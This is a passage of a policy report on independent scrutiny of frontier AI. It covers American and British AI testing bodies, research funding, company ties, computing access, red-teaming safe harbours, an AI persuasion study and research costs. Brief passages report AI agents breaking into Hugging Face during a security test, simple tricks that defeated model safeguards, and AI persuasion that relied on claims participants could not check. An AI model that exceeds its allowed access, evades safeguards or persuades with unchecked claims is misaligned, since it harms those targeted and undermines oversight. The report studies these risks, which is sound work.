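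A crude political screen could also flag hazard research by accident. Researchers who sued the NIH in September 2026 allege that it searches applications for 235 disfavoured terms related to diversity, equity and climate change. The Six Cities reanalysis found a stronger link between pollution and death among less educated people, and a scientist proposing to study why could easily use several of the disfavoured terms.

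The complaint that peer review is too cautious has more support among scientists. Panels often prefer safe projects, and F. Sherwood Rowland might never have won a new grant to study refrigerants. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wants a "portfolio" that mixes quick exploratory grants with longer support. The National Science Foundation has announced a dozen funding calls on this model, worth $1.5 billion, with shorter instructions and experiments in how it awards money, according to FedScoop's *NSF offers $1.5 billion in foundational research funding*. Quick grants could help someone test an early suspicion about a chemical, and longer ones could support records like the one the British kept at Halley, without requiring an appointee to approve each project.

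### State laws on tenure

Public universities also answer to state governments, and several states have changed their tenure rules. These laws keep tenure in name but add reviews of tenured faculty that can lead to dismissal.

| State | Main measures | Review after tenure | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 2023 law | Every one to six years | Dismissal on grounds that include incompetence, repeated neglect of duties and unprofessional conduct that harms the university |
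| Florida | 2022 law and 2023 state board rule | Every five years | An improvement plan of up to a year, or notice of termination for the lowest rating |
| Indiana | 2024 law and 2025 budget law | At least every five years on "intellectual diversity", with a separate review of productivity | Discipline up to dismissal |
| Ohio | 2025 law | After failing ratings in the same area in two of three years, or when administrators order one for sustained poor performance | Censure, retraining or dismissal |

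Supporters of post-tenure reviews say that taxpayers should not pay professors who have stopped working, and that students deserve to hear more than one political view. The first concern is legitimate, though the usual tenure rules already allow dismissal for incompetence. The reviews shift the burden of proof from the university, which previously had to justify dismissing a professor, to the professor, who must repeatedly justify keeping her job. Productivity reviews could be especially hard on slow hazard research. A reviewer who counted papers from any five years of the Six Cities study might have badly underestimated the study.

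The known cases under these laws and rules have mostly involved performance ratings or political speech, not hazard findings. The University of Florida gave a handful of professors the lowest rating in its first round of reviews in 2024. Indiana University reprimanded Benjamin Robinson, a tenured professor of German studies, after an anonymous complaint about political remarks in class. Texas State University dismissed the historian Thomas Alter without a hearing in September 2025 over remarks at a socialist conference. A judge temporarily restored his job, but the university dismissed him again after holding a hearing.

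Florida went further in 2023 and barred arbitration of faculty dismissals, so the university's president makes the final decision within the institution. An arbitrator reinstated Sang Hea Kil in California, but a Florida professor in the same position would have to go to court.

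## Government AI testing bodies: the American centre and the British institute

Professors at public universities and scientists at the EPA had decades of rules and custom protecting them when politicians changed their terms of employment. The government bodies that test frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, are only three years old. Britain and the United States each founded one in November 2023, when governments and AI companies met at Bletchley Park in England to discuss AI safety. Neither country has passed a law that defines its testing body's powers or protects the body's work.

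The American Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and the British AI Security Institute (AISI) both test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. Both rely on companies to let them test models before release. AISI has about eight times as much money as CAISSI and still publishes its findings, which CAISSI stopped doing in June 2026.

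| | CAISSI (United States) | AISI (United Kingdom) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive decision, no statute | Ministerial decision, no statute |
| Parent department | Commerce, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology | Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Yearly budget | Up to $10 million | About $80 million |
| Technical staff | Probably a few dozen at most | More than 100 |
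| Access to unreleased models | By agreement with each company | By agreement with each company |
| Public reports in autumn 2026 | Halted | Continuing |

The American staff figure is an estimate from the budget. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress appropriated "up to" $10 million for the centre in fiscal 2026. If each specialist costs $250,000 a year in pay, benefits and overheads, the full $10 million would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The Health Effects Institute had more than $10 million in revenue in 2025.

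### Three names in three years

The Biden administration created the American centre as the AI Safety Institute and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, the centre's main job stayed much the same: it would still evaluate models, sign voluntary agreements with companies and act as the industry's main contact in government.

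Lutnick also gave the centre work that is hard to reconcile with looking for hazards. He said it would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that the centre was also to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A published finding that an American model is dangerous would give those governments a reason to regulate it. The centre therefore has a milder version of the Atomic Energy Commission's conflicting duties, although it neither builds nor licenses AI models.

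In autumn 2025 the centre published one of its best-known assessments, which found that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, were less capable and less secure than American ones. It did not need DeepSeek's permission because these were open-weight models, whose numerical parameters anyone can download and run. The finding may well have been correct, but it also suited a department that promotes American technology, so it is weak evidence that the centre would publish something equally damaging about an American company.

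By October 2026 the centre had its present name, which uses Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence.

### The directors and the missing reports

Two directors had left the centre by the end of July 2026. In April the White House asked the first, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, to resign days after he started. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman took over, according to Mullick (2026) in *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump's AI safety chief*. In November the centre still had no permanent leader, and the head of NIST was also its acting director.

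Nobody has reported that either man left because of a test result. Still, the first departure shows how little protection the director of the country's main AI testing body has. The White House could remove him in his first days without having to prove anything, whereas a tenured professor would normally get a hearing.

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. Later that month, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government put the executive order into effect. Staff kept testing models and sharing results inside the government. Hindustan Times also reports that in May White House officials had the centre take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

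Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. The halt was supposed to be temporary, but the centre had still not resumed publishing in November, according to an Associated Press story reprinted by La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

Testing bodies have a reasonable security case for withholding some results. A detailed description of how a model broke into a network could help a criminal do the same, and a foreign government might learn which American models to steal. But a testing body can address these risks by removing technical details or delaying publication until the company has fixed the problem. A complete halt to publication also hides findings that carry no such risk. It deprives outside researchers of results they could check, and hospitals or banks of neutral advice on which models are safe to use.

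Some of the companies whose models the centre tests defended it. OpenAI discussed its importance with administration officials and asked policymakers to give it more money and support. Companies had a practical reason to prefer a civilian tester, because security officials might judge a model risky and delay its release. This preference does not mean the centre was lenient, but the centre needs the companies' permission to test their unreleased models, and if it also needs their help in Washington, it has another reason to avoid offending them.

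### Closer to the president

On 12 October 2026, CNA, citing the news website The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. About six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre.

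An Associated Press story by Garance Burke, carried by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026) on 8 November, described a looser arrangement. Two former government officials told Burke that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts agree that the White House wanted more control, but differ on whether anyone would formally change jobs. Both rely on unnamed sources, and the White House did not answer Burke's specific questions about the centre.

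Some people think the move could help. A small centre with no statute and no permanent director has little power to make other agencies listen. An official in the White House can take a warning straight to the president's advisers and settle disputes between the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies. A company would also find it harder to refuse a request from the White House than one from NIST. Supporters told the Associated Press that the centre might gain prominence and perhaps more funding.

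The centre may have less independence to lose than its critics imply. The Associated Press calls it an "independent division" of the Commerce Department, but the president can dismiss the commerce secretary, and the White House removed one director and stopped the reports while the centre was still at Commerce.

The critics mainly fear that officials will alter or soften findings to please the technology industry. Trump has promised that the United States will dominate AI, and in September he asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. A report that one of those companies had released a dangerous model would embarrass both him and the company. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, also argued that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

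So far the evidence favours the critics. In the months after Lutnick's reported invitation, the centre's public reports stopped and its budget did not grow. Its private advice may have gained influence, but outsiders can't tell without the reports. Closeness to the president could be useful if the centre had a legal duty to publish and a director whom the White House could not easily remove. Without these safeguards, the people who receive its warnings can also keep them from the public.

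### Obernolte's bill and the $100 million

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, wants to give the centre a basis in law. Congress has never formally authorised it, as FedScoop notes. The figure of $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, which press accounts often attribute to his bill, comes from a different text.

U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, is the bill devoted to the centre. It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Obernolte introduced it with members of both parties on 18 June, and the House science committee approved it unanimously a week later. He called the money "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many technical experts the centre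 could hire, and conceded that nobody yet knew the right number.

The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, agreed that the bill offered too little. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, he suggested that the centre might need even more than the amendments proposed, but he put off the decision to avoid endangering the bill.

The $100 million for 2027 to 2029 appeared in a much broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte wrote with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. According to a summary from Obernolte's office, the centre could also charge fees to large AI developers and to the private organisations it would license to check them. It could pay technical experts more than the normal government scale allows. This would help considerably with hiring, since AI companies offer salaries no ordinary federal post can match.

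| Text | Yearly authorisation | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act, as the committee approved it | $20 million | 2027–2032 | $120 million |
| Great American AI Act, discussion draft | $100 million, plus fees | 2027–2029 | $300 million, plus fees |

Neither total would be guaranteed. An authorisation sets the amount Congress says a programme may receive, but the centre gets money only if Congress also provides it in a yearly spending law. A body with a $100 million authorisation could still receive $10 million.

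The draft led to the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced together. They have since disagreed over how far it should override state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Trahan's revised outline, dated 19 November, would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal law would. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not accepted her changes by 1 December and that she might go ahead without him.

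In early December there was no sign that the House had passed either bill. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists the committee vote of 25 June as the latest step for the narrower one. Both bills will lapse unless they become law before the new Congress, with Democratic majorities in both chambers, meets on 3 January 2027. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported in late November, in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, that House Republicans hoped to pass the summer's AI bill before then. The article describes the bill as including the $100 million, which matches the June draft, so the newspaper may have relied on the older text.

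A statute would make it harder for a commerce secretary to abolish the centre, but it would do less for the centre's independence. Under the discussion draft, the secretary would still appoint the director, and the summary from Obernolte's office mentions no duty to publish test results. Either bill could pass without the centre publishing any more than it does now.

### The British institute

AISI was also originally called an AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name and said the institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons, and would not study bias or free speech. The British and American governments narrowed the stated purposes of their testing bodies within four months of each other.

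The Associated Press story in La Nación puts the American centre's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's, which implies roughly $80 million for the British institute. AISI has given its funding as £66 million a year, which is slightly more than that at recent exchange rates. Some of this pays for grants to outside researchers. The institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including people who previously worked at leading AI companies. Their experience is useful for testing, but some of them are examining former colleagues' work and might want to return to those companies.

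AISI is part of a ministry, so ministers could cut its budget or reorganise it without asking Parliament to change a law. Its parent department also tries to attract AI investment to Britain, and in 2025 it signed non-binding memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI that covered wider use of AI in Britain as well as cooperation with AISI. A minister hoping that a company will build a data centre in Britain might not welcome a damaging report about that company's latest model.

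Despite this, AISI publishes findings that developers would probably prefer to keep quiet. In its first results, in May 2024, it reported that simple tricks could get around the safeguards of all five models it tested. It did not name the models, so readers could not tell which company had done worst. Later that year it published two joint reports with its American counterpart that did name the models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In August and September 2026, while CAISSI was publishing nothing, AISI again released findings unfavourable to developers.

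These reports are good evidence that a tester can depend on companies for access and still criticise them in public, but weaker evidence that AISI publishes everything important. It has said from the start that it will release only selected results, to protect commercial secrets and national security, and outsiders cannot tell when it has withheld a finding.

Companies normally learn the results of tests on unreleased models before the public does. Early testing is largely meant to let them fix the weaknesses it finds. When the American centre signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, it said it would give them feedback on possible safety improvements. Developers also summarise AISI's findings in the system cards they issue with new models, which lets them choose what to emphasise.

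It is less clear whether a company can demand changes to a government report, because neither government appears to have published its full testing agreements. A right to correct factual errors and remove trade secrets would be reasonable, but a right to approve the conclusions would give the company the same power that Tyrone Hayes's contract gave the maker of atrazine.

### What companies can refuse

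In both countries, the government needs a company's consent to access its unreleased models. The June executive order, described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, directed agencies to design a system in which developers may give the government up to 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners receive it. The order states that this creates no requirement for a licence or advance approval. No British law compels a developer to give AISI access to an unreleased model.

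Companies do not always keep voluntary promises in full. At Bletchley Park, leading developers supported government testing of new models before release. But in 2025, according to Time magazine, Google gave AISI its Gemini 2.5 Pro model only after releasing it to the public.

The Associated Press compares AI testing with American car safety tests, in which the government crashes cars and publishes the results. The government buys most of its test cars from dealers, so a manufacturer cannot avoid a bad rating by refusing to supply one. A government tester can also pay to use an AI model that is already on sale. However, the model runs on the company's computers, so the company can close the account, and the tester sees only the version with its safeguards in place. Finding out what a model can do once someone defeats those safeguards usually requires the developer's help.

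The newest systems, AI agents, are harder to test. They are models that carry out tasks in many steps, such as searching websites and booking a flight. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that earlier methods checked only whether the final booking was correct. An agent could pass that check after making a serious mistake along the way. A tester therefore needs the full record of what the agent did, and some of that record may be available only from the developer.

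The American AI Security Act, introduced in November by Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, with the Republican Mike Lawler, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to powerful models before release, along with information about their training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, or 60 with an extension, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before release. If the NSA missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Access would no longer depend on developers' consent, but the reviews would be done by an intelligence agency that publishes far less than NIST normally does.

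The European Union already has a legal right of access. Since August 2026 its AI Office has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The office may evaluate a model when a company's documents are not enough to judge whether it is obeying the law, or when the office needs to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole Union. It can demand access through the company's software interface or by other technical means, including the source code, and may appoint independent experts to do the testing. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office is not independent of politics, since it is part of the European Commission, which also promotes European AI. Its powers apply mainly to models on the European market, so a developer can generally still refuse it access to an unreleased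 model.

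## University and nonprofit AI research: money, computing power and access

A tenured professor who suspects that an AI model is dangerous has much the same job security as F. Sherwood Rowland had in 1973, but she may need more money and computing power than he did. Rowland added a question to a grant he already held, and other laboratories had published the reaction rates he needed. He also needed no company's permission to study the atmosphere, whereas the company that built an AI model decides how much of it she can see. A university researcher has none of the European AI Office's powers to demand access.

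### Money from governments, foundations and AI companies

The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for much of the computing research at American universities. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, report that the NSF's total funding held steady in fiscal 2025, but it made about 20 percent fewer new grants and funded 19 percent of applications, down from 26 percent. A professor who already holds a grant could probably still use some of it to follow up a suspicion, as Rowland did, but one who needs a new grant is less likely to get it than a year earlier.

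The NSF also had an AI safety programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, and announced $10.9 million in awards under it in partnership with two philanthropies, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Part of the money came from private donors, as Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the programme. NSF has since archived the call for proposals. Granted AI, which sells services to grant applicants, reports that the NSF and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, are planning a programme called AI Forge, with university grants of roughly $750,000 to $3 million. Each project would last at most a year, which is long enough to test a current model but too short to follow its effects on people.

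Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a larger fund, the Alignment Project, which it launched in 2025 to support research on alignment, meaning methods for making AI systems do what people intend. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Recipients can also get computing time and advice from AISI researchers. In February 2026 the UK government promised a second round in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. AISI now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

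Some of the money comes from companies whose models the research is about. The backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, as well as public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces a contribution of $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total. OpenAI says the money does not influence which projects AISI picks. That is credible for the first round, because AISI already had a pool of expert-reviewed proposals when OpenAI joined. In a later round, AISI would have to stay on good terms with donors who could decline to give again.

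The fund's choice of subjects limits its value to hazard science more than its donors do. OpenAI lists computational complexity, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography among the fields the fund covers. It argues that companies are best placed for work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders can explore ideas that do not fit any company's plans. Outsiders may well be good at this, and a theoretical breakthrough could prevent a great deal of harm. But a professor of game theory is unlikely to discover that a particular product is dangerous, so a company can fund her research with little risk to its sales.

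The AI Safety Fund supports work closer to hazard testing, but the companies have more control over it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up with several philanthropies in October 2023, and the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* puts its size at more than $10 million. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, then took over.

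| Programme | Main funders | Amount | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | NSF and two philanthropies | $10.9 million in one set of awards | Archived |
| Alignment Project | Governments, AI companies and philanthropies | Over £27 million (about $36 million) | Closed to applications |
| AI Safety Fund | Four AI companies and philanthropies | Over $10 million | Remaining money reserved for narrow projects |

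The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, selected from over 100 proposals, that shared more than $5 million in December 2025. Some of their projects test whether AI agents can carry out tasks that lead to large-scale harm, and these tests could produce findings the sponsors dislike. Unlike the Health Effects Institute (HEI), which also takes industry money, the AI Safety Fund has no government partner.

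Only four of the 11 recipients are universities. Most of the others are nonprofits and small firms, such as Apollo Research and SecureBio, which can hire quickly and specialise in testing. But their staff have no tenure, and a nonprofit that loses its main funder may have to lay off the people who made an unwelcome discovery.

### Professors with company ties

In 2021 Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared the technology industry's support for academics with the tobacco industry's. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) summarises their main result, which is that a large majority of the computer science professors they studied had at some point worked for a big technology company or received money or an award from one. The result is now old, and the figure counts a small prize from ten years ago the same as a current job.

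Later researchers have mostly counted papers, which are easier to collect than professors' financial histories. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers on language processing, the field that produced chatbots. About 28 percent had at least one author with a company affiliation, and in 2024 more than a third did. Fewer than 3 percent had only company authors, so nearly all the other papers with company authors were collaborations with universities or other non-commercial bodies. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) similarly finds company collaboration in around a quarter of AI papers.

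Direct funding is less common. Gnewuch and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, searched the acknowledgements of papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded about 10 percent of the papers, while public or nonprofit bodies funded 51 percent. The company share peaked at 11 percent in 2020 and fell to 9 percent by 2022. These figures are reassuring about who pays for university AI research, but they end just as the chatbot boom began and leave out funding that authors did not acknowledge.

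Many industry ties may go undisclosed. In the neighbouring field of social media research, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) estimates that academics with ten years of industry ties disclosed them in only about 58 percent of their papers. Academics with a single year of ties disclosed them at a slightly lower rate. Bosten and Kleinberg note that the main language-processing association did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest, and they suggest adding a statement or checkbox at submission.

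None of these studies shows what share of AI professors currently take company money, and they leave out professors who have gone to work for the companies. TuttoTech's *Le Big Tech svuotano le università* (2026), which retells an article in The Atlantic, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind together employ more than 80 current or former professors. One had headed the electrical engineering and computer science department at Berkeley. Academics who move to industry publish an estimated 65 percent less.

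Pay is part of the reason AI researchers leave universities for industry. *Attention and Money Is All You Need* reports that the threshold or average pay for the top 1 percent of earners among AI researchers in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million, adjusted for inflation, while top academic salaries barely changed. Tenure can keep a university from dismissing a critic, but it doesn't give her a reason to turn down an industry job that pays several times her salary.

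### Computing power

Most AI research runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic could use about four GPUs at a time and 85 percent had no budget for renting more. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a report on an NSF workshop, describes researchers who test ideas on one GPU, then share a handful of eight-GPU servers with the rest of their department or university. One group got most of its GPUs through industry collaborations, including $70,000 in credits from the software company Oracle.

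Companies work on a much larger scale. Allen and Taufer report that the computing power used to train notable models has been doubling about every five months. Industry produced nearly 90 percent of the notable models of 2024, and the research group Epoch AI found none from a university. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives an older comparison, in which Google spent $1.5 billion on DeepMind alone, as much as the US government allocated to all non-defence academic AI research.

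The main American attempt to narrow the gap is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers computing time, data and models. The NSF started it as a pilot in early 2024 with help from technology companies. It supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. If the computing power used to train a leading model doubled every five months, it would have grown 64-fold over the same period.

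In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million for a permanent operations centre for the government's AI research resource, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center* had reported a plan to spend that much every year for up to five years, so the award may be smaller than researchers expected. The money is mainly for running the resource. Its computing capacity will depend on contributions from public agencies and companies, and a company could stop contributing.

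In August 2026 the NSF announced $100 million for State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, which will bring together state and local governments, universities, companies and philanthropies. The hubs are meant to support AI-enabled discovery in every discipline, so safety researchers will probably have to compete with biologists and physicists for computing time. The count of 900 NAIRR teams does not separate out safety research, which makes it hard to say what share of public computing power goes to finding hazards.

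Brandi Geurkink, who runs the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, told Tech Brew that government computing programmes also need safeguards against government influence. The Atomic Energy Commission's treatment of John Gofman lends some support to her concern. An agency that allots computing time could refuse a critic's request without affecting the critic's salary or grant.

The gap with industry matters less for hazard research than it first appears, though, because testing a model takes far less computing power than training one. A researcher can pay to use a company's model without having any GPUs of her own, but she needs GPUs to examine a model's internal workings, and four may not be enough. Four chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold 320 gigabytes, while a model with a trillion parameters, about the size of some of the largest open-weight models, takes up around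 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. A shared university server or a NAIRR allocation could provide the extra memory, but neither could give her access to a model that its developer keeps private.

### What each kind of access allows

| Access | What a researcher can study | What she cannot study | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid interface | The model's answers and their effects on people | Its parameters, its training data, and how it behaves without safeguards | The developer, by closing her account or retiring the model |
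| Open-weight model | Its internal workings, and its behaviour after retraining or without safeguards | Usually its training data; any model the developer keeps closed | Nobody, in practice, once she has a copy |
| Work inside a company | Unreleased models, training records and logs of what AI agents did | Whatever the company does not show her | The company |

With a paid interface, the researcher sends text to the company's computers and gets the model's reply. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) describes early arrangements by the NSF and the Department of Energy that let researchers pay for this access through their grants. Such access works well for studying a model's answers to users. But if the developer retires the model, nobody can repeat the experiment, and a long record like the one at Halley is hard to keep.

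A developer cannot take back copies of an open-weight model, so researchers can keep testing it, much as Tyrone Hayes could buy atrazine after he left his sponsor's project. Another laboratory can also repeat a test on exactly the same model years later. However, closed models may not share the dangers found in an open-weight one, and tests on weaker open models will miss dangers that appear only in the most capable closed models.

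Developers also restrict some new models, offering them only to selected customers at first or giving the public a version that refuses certain requests. This can prevent harm when a model is good at breaking into computers. But it also lets the developer choose which outsiders can study the abilities that prompted the restrictions, and a professor who has criticised the company may not be among them.

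### Terms of use and safe harbours

Researchers who pay for access to a model may still not be free to run the tests they want. To find out whether a model will help someone make a weapon, a researcher has to ask it for that help, which the developer's terms of use may forbid. The company could suspend her account or threaten to sue, and tenure does not protect her from either.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that developers make two voluntary commitments. ("Red teaming" means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not take legal action over good-faith research in the public interest if the researcher followed established practices for reporting security flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not close the researcher's account for such research.

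A company could reasonably object that a criminal would also claim to be doing research. The reporting rules partly address this, since a criminal has little reason to tell the company about a weakness. Someone must still decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. The proposal would not leave that decision to the company's "sole discretion", whereas Meta's and Anthropic's policies did at the time. An independent decision would give a researcher's account some of the protection that a hearing gives a tenured job. But the commitments would be voluntary, so a company could withdraw them, and a promise not to sue would not bind a prosecutor.

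### A finding from outside: AI and persuasion

Outsiders can still make important discoveries with models already on the market. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI is more persuasive than skilled humans. AISI funded the research and employed five of the eight authors. The team also included academics from Oxford, Stanford and the London School of Economics. It ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade.

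In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned the participant to a text conversation with either an AI model or a human persuader, without revealing which. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and afterwards the participant rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic, so that the team could subtract any change that would have happened anyway.

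The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
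| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The team then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI's lead shrank from 6.0 points before this coaching to 4.1 afterwards, measured against the AI results from the same experiment. The lead disappeared only when the team made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater. Normally the AI wrote 294 words in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half.

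Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI was more persuasive because it gave more information. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims per conversation explained 89 percent of the differences in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims explained 75 percent, and participants mostly could not tell when claims were false. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because the team did not randomly vary the number of claims, and the restricted AI differed in both speed and length.

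The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Those who had talked to canvassers gave an average of 6.6 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to an AI gave 21.3 pence more. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

In September 2026 the team resurveyed 2,782 people from the first three experiments, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. The team also detected no effect on a new donation. The participants were paid volunteers who chatted by text with strangers, so the results may not hold when a candidate speaks to voters in person or a friend gives advice.

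This research needed thousands of participants and a custom website, but it did not require access to the models' internals. The models included publicly available versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. A university team with enough money could attempt a similar study, although a developer might treat automated political persuasion as a breach of its terms.

Other scientists can check the statistics because the team published its data and code, but they cannot read most of the conversations. AISI does not share transcripts with third parties, partly because they contain personal information and partly because someone could use them to train a more persuasive AI. If a serious dispute arose, AISI could let a second team read the transcripts in a secure facility, as HEI did with the Six Cities data.

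### Evaluators inside the companies

Customers cannot find evidence of some hazards. In August 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an investigation of OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. METR examined how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. An outsider with a paid account could not have carried out this investigation, because the agents' messages and reasoning were in OpenAI's records.

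METR's investigation shows that a company will sometimes let outsiders examine an embarrassing failure and publish what they find. But Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, so OpenAI would have had to explain it anyway. A company has less reason to invite investigators when nobody outside knows anything went wrong. Unlike federal workplace investigators, METR has no right of entry.

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. These evaluators could notice problems during training, months before a government tester or a professor sees the finished model. They could also learn which questions to ask, which is difficult for someone who sees only what the company shares.

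Evaluators' independence will depend on the terms of their agreement with the company. If the company pays an evaluator's salary, can remove her without giving a reason and must approve her report, she will have less protection than Gofman had at Livermore, because he had a professorship to return to. A stronger agreement would have someone else pay her, let the company remove her only for stated causes, and allow her to publish after a set delay for fixing security flaws. The company would still own the models and records, and it could decline to renew the agreement unless a law required otherwise.

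## What publicly funded scrutiny of AI would cost

Evaluators inside AI companies and professors outside them both need money that the companies cannot withdraw. Paying for 100 permanent university posts with research money would cost roughly $40 million to $107 million a year. A shared cluster of chips and an institute for testing unreleased models would bring the total to between $96 million and $254 million. The calculation has four parts:

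Yearly cost = (posts × full cost per post) + (chip-hours × price per chip-hour) + testing fees + secure facilities

Salaries, benefits and chip prices come from published figures. Overheads, staff numbers, the volume of testing and the cost of secure facilities are assumptions, and readers who disagree with them can substitute their own.

### The price of a post

The Computing Research Association's *Faculty Salaries*, a survey of pay in university computing departments, gives 2025 median nine-month salaries of $131,032 for American assistant professors and $203,943 for full professors. The 90th percentile for full professors is $272,983. The median full professor would earn about the same amount if paid at the same rate for twelve months. The median for postdoctoral researchers is $66,504.

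Employers also pay for benefits. AAUP's *The Annual Report on the Economic Status of the Profession, 2025-26* (2026) reports averages of $13,281 for retirement and $15,034 for medical insurance per covered professor. The table includes payroll tax and, by assumption, the same benefits for postdocs.

| Yearly cost of one post | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Professor's salary | $131,000 | $273,000 |
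| Professor's benefits and payroll tax | $38,000 | $44,000 |
| Postdocs, with benefits and payroll tax | $100,000 (one) | $248,000 (two, paid for twelve months) |
| Research money | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| University overhead | $80,000 (25 percent) | $358,000 (50 percent) |
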